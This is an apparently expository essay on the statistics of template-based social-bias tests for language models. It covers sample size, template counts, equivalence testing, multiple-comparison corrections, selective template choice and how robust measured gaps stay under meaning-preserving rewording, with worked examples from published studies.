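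Ethayarajh builds a confidence interval from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values can stray from its true mean. The inequality doesn't require a normal distribution. For n independent examples, half of each kind,

P(the measured gap is wrong by more than t) ≤ 2 × exp(−nt² / (2σ² + 4t/3))

Each wrong answer contributes +2 or −2 to the gap, depending on the kind of sentence, and each right answer contributes 0. The average contribution is the difference in error rates, and σ² is the variance of one contribution. Ethayarajh sets σ² to 4, the largest variance possible for values between −2 and +2. The test then needs at least 11,903 examples for the 95% interval around a 5-point gap to exclude zero. That is 3.8 times as many as the 3,160 in WinoBias, then the largest data set of this kind. By the same formula, the interval for a gap measured on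 WinoBias excludes zero only if the gap is at least 9.75 points.

That number is large mostly because it assumes a variance of 4, which would require the system to get every sentence wrong and therefore have no accuracy gap. If the test set contains half of each kind by design, the variance within each half is 4 × error rate × (1 − error rate), which is at most 1. With σ² = 1, Bernstein's inequality requires only about 3,050 examples, slightly fewer than WinoBias contains.

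A normal approximation gives an even smaller number. The standard error of the gap is at most 1/√n, so the 95% confidence interval around an observed gap of 5 points excludes zero with (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,540 examples. But if the true gap is 5 points, about half of all samples will show a smaller one, so a test with this many examples has only 50% power. Raising the power to 80% means adding 0.84 to the 1.96, which gives (2.80/0.05)², or about 3,140 examples.

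These figures assume an accuracy near 50%, where answers vary most. If the system gets 90% of one kind of sentence right and 85% of the other, about 1,370 examples give 80% power. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) shows that the required sample also depends on accuracy in face recognition. Detecting a gap of 1.22 points between women and men requires a sample of 13,708 when the system recognises about 86% of faces, but only 6,189 when it recognises about 94%.

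These figures all assume independent examples, so they don't hold when sentences share templates. If the accuracy gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test has ten templates, the standard error can't fall below 10/√10 = 3.2 points. A 5-point gap is then at most 1.6 standard errors from zero, however many sentences the test has.

### How many templates a test needs

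For a claim about other templates of the same kind, the tester should plan the number of templates first. If each template has many fillers, the standard error of the average gap is the between-template standard deviation divided by √T. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 2.80 times the standard error, so

T = (2.80 × between-template standard deviation / true gap)²

With a true gap of 0.01 and a between-template standard deviation of 0.02, T is 31.4, so the test needs 32 templates. A t-test on the template-level gaps needs 34 because its cut-off is stricter. The seven-template example has almost the same gap and spread, and a test with seven such templates would detect the gap only about one time in five.

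The number of templates required depends on the square of the between-template standard deviation. The table lists the number required for a t-test to have 80% power.

| Between-template standard deviation | True gap 0.005 | True gap 0.01 | True gap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 128 | 34 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 505 | 128 | 34 |

The smallest designs rely entirely on the normal distribution. A sign-flip test, for example, can't give a significant result with five templates.

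A study that uses fewer fillers per template needs more templates. If pair differences within a template have a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the seven-template example, the required number of templates rises from 34 to 44 with 20 pairs each, and to 230 with one pair each. Using one pair per template needs the fewest model calls but requires writing 230 templates.

The number of names can also limit which gaps a test can detect. Suppose the claim covers names that the tester didn't use, and results vary between names in the same group with a standard deviation of 0.02. Detecting a gap of 0.01 with 80% power then takes at least 63 names per group, even with unlimited templates.

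The "true gap" in the formula should be the smallest gap that would matter to someone using the system. Using the gap from a pilot instead is risky, because a pilot with few templates can easily overestimate the gap, which leads to too few templates in the main test.

### Estimating the spread between templates

The between-template standard deviation has to come from earlier results or a pilot. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against standard power formulas that count every response. It recommends counting independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, and taking the variance from pilot data on language models rather than from studies of people.

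A small pilot gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation of template-level gaps. Suppose a pilot finds a standard deviation of 0.02 and the gaps follow a normal distribution. The table gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation and the number of templates needed to detect a gap of 0.01 at each end of that interval.

| Templates in the pilot | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Templates needed (approximate) |
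|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 to 0.075 | 12 to 440 |
| 7 | 0.013 to 0.044 | 15 to 155 |
| 10 | 0.014 to 0.037 | 17 to 107 |
| 15 | 0.015 to 0.032 | 19 to 80 |
| 30 | 0.016 to 0.027 | 22 to 59 |

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* similarly calls variances estimated from four prompts highly uncertain and recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. Even ten paraphrases leave a sixfold range here. Qiu's pilot method needs at least 15 sources. Qiu also cites simulations by Eldridge and colleagues, which found that pilots for cluster-randomised trials are usually too small for this purpose.

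Earlier results can provide an estimate of the spread with less work. Qiu points out that a team testing successive versions of a system can use each evaluation as a pilot for the next. For a bias test, the team would have to save the gap for every template, not only the average. The spread may also change from one model to the next, so a cautious team would plan with a value from the upper part of the interval.

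### Showing that a gap is small

A test with few templates will often miss a real gap. If a system has a true gap of 0.01 and the spread is 0.02, about four out of five tests with seven templates will find "no significant difference". If that result counted as evidence of fairness, testers could make a system more likely to pass by writing fewer templates.

Fairness audits outside language testing have the same problem. Anterior, which automates decisions about whether health insurers will approve treatments, uses significance tests only for preliminary screening. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) bases its main assessment on whether a confidence interval falls within a tolerance band set in advance.

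An *equivalence test* makes this idea precise. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual version, the *two one-sided tests* procedure (TOST). The tester first fixes a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and then runs two tests:

1. The null hypothesis of one test is that the gap is at or above the upper margin.
2. The null hypothesis of the other is that the gap is at or below the lower margin.

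If both tests reject their null hypotheses at the 0.05 level, the tester can conclude that the gap lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval is inside the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test can show that a gap is exactly zero. However, this procedure can rule out gaps large enough to matter.

In the seven-template example, the average gap is 0.010 and the standard error is 0.0074, which gives a 90% interval from about −0.004 to 0.024. The interval extends past the margin of 0.02, so the system fails the equivalence test. The gap is also not significantly different from zero, so the data are consistent with both no gap and a gap too large to accept.

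Equivalence tests often need more templates than ordinary ones. With a spread of 0.02 and a margin of 0.01, a system with no average gap needs about 36 templates to pass 80% of the time. A system with a true gap of 0.005 needs about 100, because it is closer to the margin.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) adopts TOST because it requires the firm to demonstrate compliance. With an ordinary test, a model passes unless the test finds a significant disparity. That favours firms with little data, while a firm with a very large data set can fail over a trivial gap. An auditor who wants to accuse a firm of a violation needs the opposite test, which checks whether the gap is convincingly above the margin. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes certifying compliance from early screening, where missing a serious disparity may be worse than a false alarm.

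The choice of margin can decide the result. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) takes its margin from the US "four-fifths rule" on hiring, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a screening model accepts 50% of men, it would have to accept at least 40% of women. No comparable rule exists for scores such as the intensity of fear, so the tester has to justify a margin based on how the scores will be used.

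The tester must also choose the margin before seeing the results. *Relative Bias* (2025), which compares one language model with several baseline models, sets the margin to a constant times the standard deviation of the baselines' bias scores. The more the baselines disagree, the easier it is for the target model to pass, and the researcher also chooses the constant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin the data support. In the seven-template example, that margin would be about 0.024, which readers could compare with their own standard.

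Passing an equivalence test on the average gap does not show that the gaps on individual templates are small. If the average gap is zero and template-level gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02, about a third of templates have a gap larger than 0.02 in either direction.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Many audits compare several groups, models and metrics. Five groups, four models and three metrics give 60 tests. If no gap exists anywhere and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

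Three corrections are common. For m tests, they work as follows:

- **Bonferroni** compares every p-value with 0.05/m.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** also sorts the p-values, but compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m. It finds the largest k that passes and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

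Bonferroni and Holm keep the probability of even one false positive at 5% or less. Holm never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni and often gives more. Benjamini–Hochberg instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Suppose an audit makes eight comparisons.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
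|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | All three |
| 0.0065 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.0125 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.018 | 0.00625 | 0.010 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.03125 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | None |
| 0.200 | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 0.04375 | None |
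| 0.700 | 0.00625 | 0.050 | 0.050 | None |

Without correction, six results would be significant. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five.

Holm suits an audit whose results will be used to claim that a particular model is biased against a particular group, because a single false positive would be serious, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for gaps to investigate further. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of how language models explain people's successes and failures, uses Benjamini–Hochberg for its main results and Holm as a stricter check.

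The Holm and Bonferroni corrections are valid no matter how the tests depend on each other. This matters for template tests because every comparison uses the same templates and often the same baseline group. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but not all forms of dependence.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, applies Holm separately to 72 tests of violent content and 96 tests of unequal decisions. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrects for the many words tested within each comparison, but not across its nine domains, its models or its metrics, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive. Either choice is reasonable if it is reported, but a tester who groups the tests after seeing the p-values can pick the grouping that makes a result significant.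 Kotawala avoids this by declaring the groups in advance.

A stricter threshold requires more data. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by 2.11. For a gap of 0.01 and a spread of 0.02, a t-test would then need about 72 templates instead of 34.

A sign-flip test needs at least 15 templates to meet Kiritchenko and Mohammad's threshold of 0.05/438 = 0.000114, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.000122 with 14 templates and 0.000061 with 15. With exactly 15, all the gaps must favour the same group. Holm's correction applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value, so it doesn't make the first significant result easier to get. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can work with fewer templates. With the corpus's eleven, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00098, which passes if at least nine of the 438 tests reach it.

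Correcting for many comparisons can't fix p-values that come from the wrong test. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines audits for bias against combinations of identities, which often flag a combination if the model treats it more differently than either identity alone. This can happen even when the two effects merely add up. For example, if a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, adding the effects places a Muslim woman 5 points from the reference (√(3² + 4²)), farther than either identity alone.

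Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial data sets in which identities never interact, each with 738 combinations. The usual criterion, combined with a test only of whether identity has any effect, flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per data set. Their own method, which compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects and controls the error rate across all 738, flagged an average of 0.09. When they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, this error control weakened, and the method falsely flagged at least one combination in 20% of data sets. Likewise, a Bonferroni correction for 438 tests would not make up for a t-test that treats 1,540 pairs from seven templates as independent.

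### Counting the significant results

Some studies count their significant tests and check whether there are more than chance would produce. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, do this for language models acting as judges in Chinese criminal cases. They took 1,100 real judicial documents and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's religion or whether the court broadcast the trial. They varied 65 of these facts, which they call labels. Many labels have more than two values, so they made 96 comparisons with a reference value.

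For each comparison, a regression estimates how the change affects the length of the sentence, with standard errors clustered by document. The documents play the role of templates here, and 1,100 of them are plenty. The difficulty lies in the next step. Hu and colleagues treat the 96 comparisons as independent trials, each with a 10% chance of a p-value below 0.1 if the model has no bias. The probability of k or more significant results is then

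P = Σ (from j = k to 96) C(96, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(96 − j)

where C(96, j) is the number of ways to choose j comparisons out of 96. They repeat the calculation with a threshold of 0.05. With the models' random variation turned down to a minimum, 14 of 15 models had significantly more biased labels than chance would explain.

The comparisons are not fully independent because those for one label share a reference value. If the reference version happens to receive unusual criminal sentences, several comparisons can become significant together. With GLM 4 Flash, cases with Muslim, Buddhist and Christian prosecutors all received sentences about 3% shorter than cases with atheist prosecutors. These count as three significant results, but they could all come from the wording about atheists.

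Dependence between comparisons doesn't change the expected number of false positives, 9.6, but makes that number vary more. If the comparisons are independent, its standard deviation is 2.9. For a version of DeepSeek R1 with 32 billion parameters, 25 comparisons were significant, which is 5.2 standard deviations above the expected number. If the average correlation between the significance results were only 0.05, the standard deviation would be 7.0, and the same count would be 2.2 standard deviations above the expected number.

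The actual correlation is unknown. Shared reference values alone would probably produce a correlation well below 0.05, because most pairs of comparisons use different reference values. But all the labels also appear in the same documents, which could raise the correlation. Hu and colleagues' robustness checks include clustering by type of crime, counting other kinds of punishment and dropping cases from before 2014, but none of these addresses dependence between labels.

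A simulation by Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, shows how much dependence between tests can matter. They generated 100 tests with no real effects, of which 34 were independent and 66 formed two groups with correlations of 0.2 and 0.5. Fisher's method, which combines p-values assuming they are independent, wrongly found at least one effect in 23% of runs, compared with 5% for a method based on Bonferroni.

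A better calculation would use the data to estimate how the number of significant results varies by chance. For labels with two values, the tester can randomly flip the signs of all of a document's differences together or leave them all unchanged, as in a wild cluster bootstrap, and then recount the significant results. The tester can repeat this many times and compare the real count with the simulated ones. Because each document's differences are flipped together, the simulated counts reflect the dependence between labels.

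Even a valid test of the number of significant results would show only that some labels have an effect, not which ones. After a Holm correction of the p-values that Hu and colleagues report for DeepSeek R1, only one of the 25 results remains significant, the one for the defendant's ethnicity. For Gemini Flash 1.5, at least 12 of 34 remain significant. Hu and colleagues report a p-value of 0 for overall bias in both models, but the evidence about specific labels is much stronger for Gemini.

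Hu and colleagues also combine all the models in a single test of this kind. Independence is harder to defend in that test, because every model received the same documents and the same sentences about each label. For instance, the defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but a different wording of "the defendant has no savings" might have changed many of those results at once.

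### Choosing templates after seeing the results

Corrections for multiple comparisons cover only the tests that the researcher reports. If the researcher tries many templates and keeps the ones that show a gap, the p-value can be meaningless.

Suppose a tester writes 40 templates for a system with no average gap and a between-template standard deviation of 0.02. Keeping only the ten that lean most towards women gives an average gap of about 0.025 and a t-statistic of around 8. Even with milder selection, where the tester writes 20 templates and drops the five that lean most towards men because they "don't work", about half of such tests will show a significant gap in favour of women.

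Adding templates until the result is significant also makes false positives more likely. If no gap exists, a tester who runs the test after every ten templates, up to 50, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will still find one about 14% of the time.

*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) describes the same practice in language model research generally, where researchers modify prompts until the results match their hypothesis. The paper notes that they can do this without intending to deceive. A researcher can easily take a template that shows no gap for a badly written one.

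A tester can still remove bad templates for reasons unrelated to the gap. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, dropped decisions in which "yes" was not clearly a good outcome. A tester can also develop templates on one model and test another, although models with similar training may share the same quirks. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which researchers register their plan for a model that doesn't exist yet, so they can't have tried their prompts on it.

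*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* suggests registering a study in several stages, because prompts usually need development. For a template test, the first stage could specify the kind of sentence, the groups and the smallest gap that matters. After a pilot, the second stage could specify the templates, fillers, statistical test and family of comparisons. The main test should use templates that were not in the pilot, so that the pilot's results can't influence which templates are chosen.

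If a tester has tried several sets of templates, the remedy is to report the results from all of them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which studies errors in research that uses language models to label text, recommends publishing the effect sizes and p-values from every model and prompt tried. In a template test, that would include the gap measured on each discarded template and the reason for discarding it.

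## Checking whether the gap holds when templates are reworded

A tester who fixes the templates in advance can't pick the ones that happen to show a gap, but the gap may still depend on the templates' exact wording. For example, the tester could have written "[PERSON] feels [EMOTION]" as "The way [PERSON] feels is [EMOTION]". A *meaning-preserving rewording* like this should not change the answer or the social content of the test, so the gap should stay about the same.

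The check has four steps:

1. Before running the test, write several rewordings of each template, with the same blanks and fillers.
2. Ask reviewers who have seen no results whether each rewording keeps the correct answer and the social content. Drop those that fail.
3. Run the original and all the rewordings with the same settings. If the model's output is partly random, run the original several times as well.
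4. Compare the size of the gap, its direction and, if the test covers several models, their order.

Researchers have to write the rewordings before they see the results, because anyone who keeps rewording a template until its gap disappears will probably succeed. Seshadri and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and kept them fixed, rather than searching for wordings that would make a particular model fail. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive, altered the punctuation, substituted synonyms or added short phrases. A small group of experts in language processing then reviewed the rewordings and decided by majority vote which ones to keep.

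Every version uses the same fillers, so the tester can make the comparison in step 4 pair by pair. For each counterfactual pair, the tester subtracts the score difference in the original from the score difference in the rewording. The average of these changes estimates how much the rewording moved the gap in that template. To test whether a type of edit, such as changing to the past tense, moves the gap in general, the tester needs one average change per template and a test that treats the templates as the sample.

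### The first study: four tasks and one small model

In 2022, Seshadri and colleagues applied their rewordings to published templates for four tasks. They used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained a separate copy for each of three tasks. The fourth task was filling in a missing word, which RoBERTa learns in its original training.

The first task, classifying sentences as positive or negative, used the seven emotional templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 40 rewordings. A paired t-test on each version had three possible outcomes.

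| Verdict on the original | Rewordings | Higher for male | No significant gap | Higher for female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher for male (six templates) | 35 | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| No significant gap (one template) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 40 rewordings received a different verdict from their original, but only one reversed the direction of a significant gap. The other twelve crossed the significance threshold, which is much weaker evidence of disagreement. For example, an original template might have a gap of 0.010 and its rewording a gap of 0.006, each with a standard error of 0.004. Only the original's gap is significant (t = 2.5, versus 1.5 for the rewording). But the gaps differ by just 0.004, and if their errors are independent, that difference has a standard error of 0.0057, so it is far from significant (t = 0.7).

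Many verdicts would change even if rewording had no effect. If every test had 80% power, about 20% of the rewordings of a significant template would miss the threshold by chance, and 80% of the rewordings of the nonsignificant template would pass it, for a total of 11 changes out of 40. This calculation assumes independent errors, but Seshadri and colleagues mostly reused the same fillers, so chance alone would probably produce fewer changes. Some of the 13 changes are therefore likely to be real effects of wording, but the count doesn't show how many. It also misses effects that leave the verdict unchanged, such as a gap that halves but stays significant.

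Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. One version of "[PERSON] feels [EMOTION]" says that the person "is dealing with" a situation. It no longer states a feeling, and it needs words that describe the situation, like "vexing" instead of "furious". The same sentence is also listed as a rewording of another template. Seshadri and colleagues accept this and ask only that a rewording convey something similar to the original.

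The largest shifts occurred in the missing-word task. Its original template was "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", and it measured the percentage of traits that RoBERTa linked more strongly to male words than to female words.

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]" (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "[TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE]" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE]" | 6.1% | 2.7% |
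| Average of all four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

A researcher using the original wording would conclude that RoBERTa associates most traits with women, while one using the past tense would conclude that it associates most of them with men. This measure also has a threshold, since it counts the traits that score above zero. If many scores are close to zero, a small shift in all of them can change the percentage a lot. The conclusion is clearly fragile, but we can't tell from the percentages how much the underlying associations changed.

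The third task, *natural language inference*, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor rules out "A man bought a bagel", so the correct answer is "neutral". The original test's creators generated about two million sentence pairs from a single template, which gave a very precise estimate of the gap, but only for one sentence pattern. RoBERTa's rate of neutral answers was 11.4 percentage points lower for female words than for male ones. With the sentences in the passive, it was 17.5 points higher for female words. Averaged over three rewordings, it was 2.8 points higher. The paper lists this as a 75% reduction in the gap, although the gap also changed direction.

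Seshadri and colleagues measured how unevenly errors in toxic comment detection fall across sentences about different identities. After rewording, unevenness in false alarms fell by 25%, but unevenness in missed toxic comments rose by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. About 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences come from one of the five templates, so these results mostly describe that template.

### Longer sentences, synonyms and negation

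In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) ran a similar check on fewer tasks but more models. One of their two benchmarks was Winogender, which its creators meant only as a diagnostic tool. Its 120 templates each describe a person with an occupation and another participant, such as an engineer and a client. The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a system links "he" to one person and "she" to the other, so a higher score means more measured bias.

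The table shows five of the eight versions. The added clauses were neutral ones, such as "who just returned from the beach".

| Version | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 5.8 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| Synonyms | 7.9 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 | 12.1 |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5 | 5.5 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| Clause after the participant | 10.3 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
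| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9 | 5.4 | 15.6 | 25.5 | 9.8 |

With synonyms, Longformer's mismatch rate rises from 9.2% to 12.1%. The original test has 240 pairs of "he" and "she" sentences, so this is a rise from 22 mismatches to 29, which is only about one standard error if the errors are independent.

The result for the large UnifiedQA model is harder to attribute to chance. Its bias score rises by 8 to 10 points when an extra clause follows the occupation, but hardly changes when the same clause follows the participant. The model looks slightly less biased than the base model on the original sentences, but much more biased when a clause follows the occupation. This regular pattern suggests that the model has trouble with sentence structure and that the benchmark counts some of that trouble as gender bias.

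The adjectives are a less suitable edit than the clauses because many people associate some of the 33, such as "beautiful", "gentle", "aggressive" and "strong", more with one gender. Calling an engineer "beautiful" may well affect how a system interprets "he", and that would be a change in social content.

The second benchmark, BiasNLI, is the bagel test, but Selvam and colleagues scored it by the overall percentage of neutral answers. A higher percentage means less measured bias.

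| Model | Original | Clause added | Verb negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 44.81 | 60.85 | 45.76 |
| ELMo-DA | 41.64 | 40.43 | 13.40 |
| RoBERTa-base (SNLI) | 15.25 | 30.26 | 20.04 |
| RoBERTa-large (WANLI) | 16.81 | 15.69 | 10.45 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 51.32 | 60.84 | 62.63 |

Changing "bought" to "did not buy" in both sentences cut ELMo-DA's score from 41.64 to 13.40, below that of RoBERTa-base. The paper calls this a reduction in measured bias, but by its own definition, a lower score means more bias. The drop may have little to do with gender. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would give fewer neutral answers about both men and women, and this score doesn't compare the two. If the score measured the gap between the groups, an error that affected both equally would cancel out.

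Selvam and colleagues also kept the wording fixed and varied the occupations used to fill the templates. They drew 100 random subsets of the 164 occupations and rescored every model on each. With subsets of about 16 occupations, a tenth of the list, the scores of ALBERT, DistilRoBERTa and ELMo-DA overlapped heavily, and the spread shrank as the subsets grew. They take the overlap to mean that the ranking could change from subset to subset. This probably exaggerates the instability, because a subset of difficult occupations can lower all three scores together without changing their order. Comparing the models within each subset and counting how often two of them swap places would measure the instability directly.

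### Evidence from newer models

These studies used models that are now several generations old. Gan and colleagues tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main data set of *BiAxisBias* has 641,600 responses, but a smaller experiment isolates the effect of wording. In it, they asked each model whether it agreed with 200 stereotyped statements. They used five versions of the question, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?". They avoided words like "true" and "acceptable", which would have made the question about facts or norms instead of agreement.

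In 274 of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement (17.1%), the answer changed at least once across the five questions. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since a model can answer an identical prompt differently even with its randomness setting at zero. To measure this, Gan and colleagues sent the same prompt three times for 40 of the statements, and 6.3% of the answers changed. When they used three different wordings of the question instead, 10.5% changed on average, so rewording added about 4 percentage points.

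Whether even those 4 points are more than chance depends on what counts as an independent observation.

| Treated as independent | 95% interval for the added instability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 320 combinations of model and statement | 0.97 to 7.47 |
| 40 statements | 0.62 to 8.00 |
| 8 models | −0.53 to 8.97 |
| Both models and statements as samples | −2.38 to 11.06 |

The evidence that wording matters is fairly good for these eight models but inconclusive for language models in general. The estimates for individual models range from −8.25 to +15 points.

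Changes in individual answers did change the overall scores. Across the five wordings, the share of statements a model endorsed varied by 5 points for the most consistent model and by 14 for the least consistent. A gap between groups might vary less, because this share includes a model's general tendency to agree, which would cancel out when one group's score is subtracted from another's.

The order of the models was mostly stable across the five wordings. Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models, at most one was ordered differently from the overall ranking under each of four wordings, and four pairs were ordered differently under the fifth. The overall ranking averages all five wordings, which slightly favours agreement. Changing the task had a larger effect. When Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 statements into four formats modelled on existing benchmarks, 9 of the 28 pairs reversed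 at least once. For example, GPT-5.4 chose the stereotyped answer 6.75 points less often than LLaMA-3 70B in a format that asks about two people in a short story, but 24 points more often when the models had to pick the more natural of two sentences.

In the comparison that fixed the number of answers at 200 per model, the templates also differed in more than wording. Spreading the answers over one template from each of four conditions, such as different tasks or roles, reduced the average error from 10.63 points to 6.28. Using nine conditions reduced it to 3.80, and using all 18 reduced it to 1.85. This improvement supports varying templates in general, but gives little evidence of how much rewording alone would help.

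In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) kept the test sentences fixed and varied the instructions around them. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short texts. In one item, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The answer isn't in the text, so the correct choice is "not enough information". The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of anti-stereotyped ones.

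Hida and colleagues tested 26 open models, each with at most 13 billion parameters, using ten prompt formats. Two formats had no instructions, and the other eight combined each of four instructions with upper-case or lower-case option letters. On ambiguous gender questions, the difference between a model's highest and lowest bias score ranged from 2.5 to 21.8 points, with a median of about 7. Adding four solved examples to the prompt reduced the largest difference from 21.8 to 1.8 points but increased Mistral-7B's from 11.7 to 20.3.

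The rankings were less stable than in *BiAxisBias*. Hida and colleagues compared them with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for two identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For the same bias score, τ between two formats ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. At 0.43, about 29% of model pairs are in a different order. The models in this study are smaller and mostly older, which may explain part of the difference from *BiAxisBias*.

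In *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a test of stereotypes common in Bangladesh, the direction of the bias was more robust than its size when prompts were reworded. All the reported scores leaned towards the stereotype, but GPT-4.1-mini's English score varied between 0.264 and 0.475 across three wordings. The 95% interval for the highest of these scores is 0.42 to 0.52. It was calculated by resampling the 360 templates, so it does not account for prompt wording, which nearly halved the score in one case. In Bangla, one model went from the least biased of three to the most biased with a new wording, although most of those runs also used different software. Gomes and colleagues reported another model on one wording only, partly because up to 62% of its English answers were invalid under the others.

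The range, or the difference between the highest and lowest score, is easy to understand, but it tends to grow with the number of wordings. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 1.7 standard deviations for three wordings, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten. Ranges from studies with different numbers of wordings are therefore not comparable, and a tester should also report the standard deviation and the individual scores.

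### Noise or a different question

A gap that changes when templates are reworded can mean that the measurement is noisy or that the new wording measures something different. Averaging over wordings reduces noise, but if the wordings measure different things, it combines results that should be kept separate.

Some of the noise can come from scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested general abilities with twelve prompt templates and concluded that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring methods, such as matching the exact answer or comparing the probabilities of the options. When another language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less and rankings were more consistent. Hida and colleagues took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer, so their scoring method may explain some of the instability they found. A tester can check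 for this by reading a sample of the answers that changed.

Other changes plainly change the question. Marcuzzi and colleagues compare asking separately whether a school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James, with asking which of the two it should hire. On a set of decisions where someone receives a benefit, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters had a gap of about zero when asked about one person at a time. When it had to choose, the gap was 0.77 in favour of women, on a scale where 1 means that it always chooses the woman. The first figure describes a system that assesses applicants one by one and the second a system that picks between them, so neither is an error.

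Gan and colleagues followed up on five statements for which the question format seemed to change a model's opinion. Three models rejected the stereotype all 15 times when asked about it directly, but picked the stereotyped person 14 times when asked to choose between two people in a scenario. However, none of the 200 questions in the scenario format is about whether the model agrees with the stereotype. Many are about what somebody else believes or which person is more likely to have done something, so a model can pick the stereotyped person and reject the stereotype without contradicting itself.

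Smaller edits are harder to classify. One of the prompts in *BanglaBBQ* tells the model to answer "based only on the context above". This is also a hint, because the right answer in that test is often that the context doesn't say. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) investigates such cues by varying how obvious the task is to the model, and draws a parallel with psychology experiments in which people respond to what the task seems to demand. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, found that informal wording lowered bias scores by up to 8.33% in one model. Style is noise if the claim is about the content of a sentence, but a claim about how a chatbot treats people who write casually should rest on the informal result.

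The pattern of changes can help separate the two explanations. If the past tense moves the gap towards men in nearly every template, tense probably matters in its own right, and the tester should report the two tenses separately. If it moves the gap towards men in some templates and away from them in others, averaging over the tenses is reasonable. Seshadri and colleagues, for example, added an exclamation mark to six of their seven emotional templates, which would give six changes to compare. With so few, a sign-flip test could reach significance only if all six went the same way.

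A stable gap can also depend on something that all the versions share. Marcuzzi and colleagues built 54 versions of their prompt from three openings, three sets of instructions, three closing lines and two orders. Asking the model to reason step by step made the results more consistent across these versions. In the main experiment, the same request raised the Llama model's gap from 0.24 to 0.77. Someone who reworded only prompts with this request would find a large, stable gap without learning how much of it comes from the request. The 54 versions are also not independent rewordings, because they combine only eleven choices.

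A model may also have seen published templates in training. Rewording them can reveal whether its good behaviour depends on recognising the originals. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) ran three such checks in *Seeing Is Locating*, a study of geographic bias, citing Seshadri and colleagues for one of them. They found little sign that the models had memorised the material or been tuned to its templates.

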